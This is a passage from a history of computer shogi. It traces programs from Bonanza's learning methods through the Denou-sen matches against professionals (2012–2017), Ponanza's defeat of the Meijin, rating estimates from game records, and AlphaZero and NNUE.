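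Learning was probably a major cause. Several entrants in 2007 had adopted it after Bonanza's success, and Hoki published Bonanza's source code in January 2009. Gekisashi won only two of its seven games in that year's final, and according to an account from its development team, the leading programs' moves could have passed for a professional's. The leading programs judged positions far better than older programs, including Gekisashi. But many programmers also began to use several processors at once in these years, so learning was not the only cause.

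Whether this broke the earlier trend depends on how Shoreikai grades convert to amateur dan. The school's entry grade is about equal to amateur 4-dan, and Bonanza's Shoreikai 2-dan in 2007 was seven promotions above it. If each promotion is worth half an amateur dan, Bonanza had reached 7.5, close to the 7 that Matsubara's rate of one dan every two years gives for that year. If each is worth a full dan, it had reached 11, far ahead of the trend. So learning may have kept the programs on the earlier trend at a level where further gains were harder, or it may have lifted them well above that trend. The amateur results make at least some acceleration more likely.

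### Why the 2010 target remained unmet

Beating Shimizu did not meet the IPSJ's target of beating a top professional. She was the leading women's professional, but the titles Matsubara had in mind, such as Meijin and Ryuo, are separate from the women's titles. He acknowledged after the match that the original aim was still unfulfilled. In *新たな50年へ向けて* ("Toward a New Fifty Years"), the society's president, Shiratori (2011), hoped for a challenge to the Meijin in three years at the earliest.

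Lack of sponsorship had delayed the matches, but it was probably not the only reason for missing the target. In 2019, Takizawa judged that programs had reached the strength of an average professional by 2010, but not that of a top one. If he is right, a computer would probably have lost to Yoshiharu Habu in 2010 even if the society had found the money for a match.

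## The Denou-sen matches and the Meijin's defeat: the record from 2012 to 2017

Kunio Yonenaga, then president of the Japan Shogi Association, watched Bonkras win the computer championship of May 2011 and offered to play the program without a handicap. Their game in January 2012 opened the Denou-sen, a series of public matches that Dwango, the company behind the streaming site Niconico, organised with the association. Programs played 20 games in the series up to 2017, all without a handicap, winning 14, losing five and drawing one. The dates, times and results below come from Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (2020).

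| Date | Professionals | Programs | Hours each | Result for the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga (retired) | Bonkras | 3 | Won 1–0 |
| 23 March to 20 April 2013 | Five active players | Five | 4 | Won 3–1, one draw |
| 15 March to 12 April 2014 | Five active players | Five | 5 | Won 4–1 |
| 14 March to 11 April 2015 | Five active players | Five | 5 | Lost 2–3 |
| 9–10 April and 21–22 May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | Ponanza | 8 | Won 2–0 |
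| 1 April and 20 May 2017 | Amahiko Sato (Meijin) | Ponanza | 5 | Won 2–0 |

A player who used up these hours had one minute for each further move.

### A retired Meijin, then five active professionals

Yonenaga had won the Meijin title in 1993 but had long since retired. He played many practice games on a computer that Bonkras's programmer supplied. Hoki told him that programs of the Bonanza family behaved strangely if he began by moving his king one square diagonally. The professional Kazuki Kimura explains in a 2018 lecture, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence"), that this move took Bonkras away from the games it had learned from. Kimura thinks Yonenaga also hoped to cramp its position until it made pointless moves. The plan seemed to work for a while, but Bonkras broke through and won with a forced checkmate.

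Kimura thought professionals could learn almost nothing from the game about how strong programs had become, because Yonenaga was retired and his opening was so odd. They did learn how much work they would need to do before facing one. Right after losing, Yonenaga announced a match between five professionals and the top five programs of the next championship.

Koru Abe won the first game of that match, against Shueso, in March 2013. A week later Shinichi Sato lost to Ponanza. He was ahead until the middle of the game and then began to make mistakes, according to The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). The headline is right only if it excludes women's professionals, since Shimizu was active when she lost to Akara. Kohei Funae then lost to Tsutsukana, and Yasuaki Tsukada drew with Puella α, the successor to Bonkras. In the last game GPS Shogi, running on about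 700 computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura. He belonged to Class A, the league that decides who challenges the Meijin, and no program had beaten a Class A player before.

### Frozen programs and a handicap for the humans

For the 2014 matches, the organisers limited each program to one computer with a six-core processor. They also froze the programs after a qualifying tournament in November 2013 and lent them to the professionals, who could practise for months against the versions they would face.

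The programs still won four games out of five. Masayuki Toyoshima was the only professional to win, beating YSS. In *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis* (2014), Hiroshi Yamashita, who also wrote YSS, rated Toyoshima second among all professionals that June, behind only Habu.

Shinya Sato's loss to the program YaneuraOu shocked many professionals. Sato built the "bear in the hole", a formation that buries the king in a corner behind its defenders. YaneuraOu won with an opening that professionals had almost given up because it was supposed to fare badly against that formation. In Kubo's *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting Analogies", 2016), an anthropologist's essay on the matches, the Ryuo titleholder Tetsuro Itodani suggests that a buried king helps a person attack without fear, and so with fewer mistakes. Because a program has no fear, he argues, a professional facing one is left with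 only the disadvantage of having spent moves on building the formation.

The professionals won the 2015 match by three games to two, but two of their wins were unusual. Selene lost to Takuya Nagase by making an illegal move. In the deciding game, Chikara Akutsu steered AWAKE into a position where he knew from his preparation that it would make a mistake. AWAKE's programmer knew about the flaw because an amateur had already exposed it in a public game, but the rules forbade him to fix it. He resigned partly in protest, with much of the game still to play.

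Matsubara called this in effect a handicap match in the professionals' favor. He described the last game as a contest in finding bugs, but noted that Akutsu had followed the rules.

There is a good case for letting the human players prepare, as Matsubara's team had let Shimizu do in 2010. Professionals study one another's games before they play, and someone who first faces a program in the match itself has had no chance to study how it plays. Practice also seems to help. On 31 December 2013 Funae beat the same version of Tsutsukana that had beaten him in April, although one game is weak evidence.

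The freeze is harder to defend. A professional who learned of a flaw in his favourite opening would change it before the match, but AWAKE's programmer could not change the program. The freeze also meant that the programs entered the match months out of date, at a time when shogi programs were improving fast. The highest rating on the Floodgate server rose from 3,252 in May 2014 to 3,626 a year later. The 2015 score is therefore poor evidence of how strong the best programs were that spring. The programs won two of the three games that did not involve an illegal move or a known bug.

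### Estimating Habu's strength without a match

Habu was not one of these opponents. Yamashita's study was mainly meant to compare Meijin of different eras, but it also offered a way to use game records alone to compare him with programs.

Yamashita used Bonanza to analyze about 6,500 games, searching 11 moves ahead in every position. When a player's move differed from Bonanza's and lowered the player's score, Yamashita counted the drop as an error. He divided the total drop by the number of moves examined and called the result the "average bad move". He left out the first 40 moves, which players often know by heart, and positions in which either side was far ahead.

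To convert this figure into a rating, he used 1,613 games from Shogi Club 24, an internet server where players of known strength compete. The stronger the players were, the smaller their errors, and the results lay close to a straight line:

rating = 4620 − 3148 × average bad move

Habu's title-match games give him a rating of 3,246, which corresponds to an average loss of about 0.44 points per move, or about a quarter of the 1.74 points gained by capturing a pawn. Yamashita then repeated the analysis with a stronger program, GPSFish.

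| Player | Games | Rating from Bonanza's analysis | Rating from GPSFish's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshiharu Habu | 536 | 3,246 | 3,347 |
| Koji Tanigawa | 286 | 3,094 | 3,139 |
| Toshiyuki Moriuchi | 105 | 3,005 | 3,151 |
| Akira Watanabe | 82 | 2,939 | 3,214 |
| NineDayFever (program) | 200 | 3,793 | 3,813 |
| GPSFish (program) | 11 | 3,320 | 3,820 |

These ratings put NineDayFever more than 450 points above Habu, enough to win over 90 per cent of their games on the usual rating formula. But Yamashita thought the programs' ratings were too high, because the method favours any player whose judgement resembles that of the program doing the analysis. Bonanza's analysis would find no errors in Bonanza's own games, and so would give it a rating of 4,620. GPSFish's rating is 500 points higher when GPSFish does the analysis than when Bonanza does, which suggests how large this effect can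 be.

NineDayFever's Floodgate rating, which is based on wins and losses, was lower, at 3,316. Yamashita thought the two servers' rating scales were roughly comparable. Of the two estimates of Habu's rating, one is above that figure and the other below, so he and the best program were probably about equal in mid-2014. The program may have been slightly ahead, because its rating came from 15-minute games and Habu's from games with many hours of thinking time.

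Yoshiyuki Kotani, the co-founder of the CSA, published another analysis in the IPSJ's magazine in August 2014, asking in its title whether programs had reached the level of the top human players. Matsubara later cited it as finding that they had caught up by February 2015. The article appeared six months before that date, so the finding was presumably a projection from the programs' rate of progress.

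Iida went much further, and Kimura heard him say in 2014 that a program could beat current professionals even when playing without its rook. Kimura thought the two sides were about equal and wondered what Iida was talking about. Toyoshima beat YSS without a handicap that same year, which makes Iida's claim hard to accept.

### The society declares the job done

On 11 October 2015, five years to the day after Akara beat Shimizu, the IPSJ announced the end of its project. Matsubara, by then chairman of the committee, wrote the declaration. He justified the decision on the grounds that programs had done at least as well as professionals in the public matches since 2010 and that, by Kotani's analysis, they were as strong as the top players.

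Matsubara regretted that no top professional had played a program since the project began. Watanabe's 2007 game did not count because it came before the project, when programs were much weaker. Even so, he judged that the society had in effect achieved its aim.

The declaration also proposed new goals. Matsubara wanted programs that could give human players of any strength a close game, programs that could teach, and programs that would develop their own style by learning from games between computers. He was pleased that professionals already used programs to check their analysis and had begun to adopt moves that programs had played first.

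### Yamasaki in 2016 and the Meijin in 2017

From 2016 the Denou-sen was a two-game match between one program and the winner of a new professional tournament, the Eio. The first winner was Takayuki Yamasaki, an 8-dan. The official rules, *電王戦 対局ルール* ("Denou-sen Rules of Play", 2016), gave each side eight hours over two days and had them alternate who moved first. The rules again restricted changes to the program after its qualifying tournament. A robot arm moved Ponanza's pieces.

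Ponanza won both games against Yamasaki, at the temples of Chuson-ji in April and Enryaku-ji in May. The long games should have suited Yamasaki, because in Yamashita's study the leading players of the past and present performed about 100 rating points better in two-day title games than in one-day ones.

Amahiko Sato, who had taken the Meijin title from Habu in May 2016, won the next Eio. This time the organisers set a time limit of five hours. According to Kimura, they thought three hours rather short for a person and six too tiring, and he believed five gave the Meijin a full chance to show his strength.

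Sato borrowed Ponanza beforehand and played it more than 150 times but hardly ever won, according to JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, a news item for language learners. Ponanza moved first in the opening game, at the Toshogu shrine in Nikko on 1 April 2017, and won. Sato moved first in the second game, at Himeji Castle on 20 May, and lost again. Both games were hard fought, but he said afterwards that Ponanza was beyond the level of the professionals of the day. Ponanza was the first program to defeat a holder of the Meijin title, according to the Government of Japan.

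The practice games are stronger evidence of Ponanza's superiority than the match. A program only as strong as Sato would win a two-game match 2–0 a quarter of the time, but his long run of defeats at home cannot be bad luck, even if he took those games less seriously. His experience also suggests that preparation had lost most of its value. In 2015 Akutsu had found a flaw in AWAKE that he could use, but two years later Sato apparently found no such flaw in Ponanza.

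Ponanza finished the series with seven wins in seven games. Kimura later thought it might have passed the professionals early on, though he had not wanted to admit it at the time. The results cannot show exactly when it passed them, because it had won three games by the end of 2015, and a player no stronger than its opponents would win three in a row one time in eight.

### The claims of May 2015, two years later

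Matsubara had said in May 2015 that a program could already outscore Habu, and he had feared that the top players might never face one. The Meijin played one within two years, but Habu did not, and he does not appear in Takizawa's list of the main games between professionals and programs up to 2017. In slides from February 2017, five weeks before Sato's first game, Matsubara was still urging a match with Habu, writing that it was now or never and that a match a few years later would be pointless.

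Sato's defeat makes it very likely that Habu would have lost to Ponanza in 2017, since Sato had taken the title from him a year earlier. The defeat is weaker evidence about 2015, because the best Floodgate rating rose by another 372 points between May 2015 and May 2017, enough for the later program to win about 90 per cent of games against the earlier one. The best evidence for 2015 is still Yamashita's estimate of rough equality in mid-2014, together with the year of rapid progress that followed. This supports Matsubara's claim about Habu but does not prove it.

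He had also predicted that a top professional who waited four or five years would lose one-sidedly. If Sato's practice results are a fair guide, programs were already that far ahead after two years.

### Programs since 2017

Ponanza was no longer clearly the strongest program when it completed its win over Sato. Earlier that May, elmo had won the computer championship, and a new version of Ponanza had come second. In December 2017 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten elmo in 90 of 100 games, losing eight and drawing two. AlphaZero had learned shogi entirely by playing against itself.

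Matsubara had expected this kind of progress. In his 2015 slides he gave the example of positions in which a king has advanced into enemy territory. These are rare in human games, but programs can produce many of them by playing each other. Tsukada's draw in 2013 had ended in such a position, with both kings safe from attack.

Ideas also began to move from shogi to chess, whereas Hoki had brought ideas from chess to shogi with Bonanza. Takizawa (2021), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2020)*, reports that Hisayori Noda adapted NNUE, a neural network that shogi programmers use to evaluate positions, for the leading chess program Stockfish. NNUE runs efficiently on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that most neural networks need.

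Kimura said in 2018 that he expected no professional to challenge a program again. More recent evidence of the programs' strength comes from games they play against each other. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the side moving first scored 83.9 per cent of the points in the final league of the May 2026 championship. Eight programs played 28 games in that league, so the first movers scored 23.5 points. People at the tournament worried that a program might eventually find a way of playing first that no opponent could beat.

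Some researchers have turned to the first of Matsubara's new goals. In *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, Fujita and Takeuchi (2024) used the average bad move measure from Yamashita's study to look for what makes a program's play seem unnatural. They wanted to help build programs that people would enjoy playing against.

### How people take being overtaken

Matsubara thought that other fields could learn from shogi what to expect, and much of what he described was people's reluctance to lose. When professionals lost to programs, angry comments flooded their blogs, some from people who did not follow shogi. The press published opinions that he thought missed the point. Everyone had known in principle that a computer would win one day, but it was still painful when it happened. More people then began to say that shogi had never had much to do with intelligence.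 Researchers call this the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

He also rejected the argument that a program trained on human games can never go beyond them. In 2013, GPS Shogi beat Miura with a move that was new to professional shogi, and the Meijin played a new move in a title game that he had copied from Ponanza.

Being overtaken also had practical consequences for professionals. Kimura recalls that it was unpleasant to explain a game to an audience and then hear that the program's analysis was different. This became easier after the Meijin lost, because nobody expected a commentator to be right every time. In October 2016, three days before Miura was due to begin a Ryuo title match, the Shogi Association suspended him on suspicion of consulting a phone during games. He denied it, and an independent committee found him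 innocent, though it also said the suspension had been unavoidable. By then another player had taken his place in the match.

In his 2017 slides, Matsubara asked why losing at shogi hurts when nobody minds that a car can outrun the fastest sprinter. He answered that people have always lost to animals and machines in speed and strength, but had never before lost to anything in intelligence.
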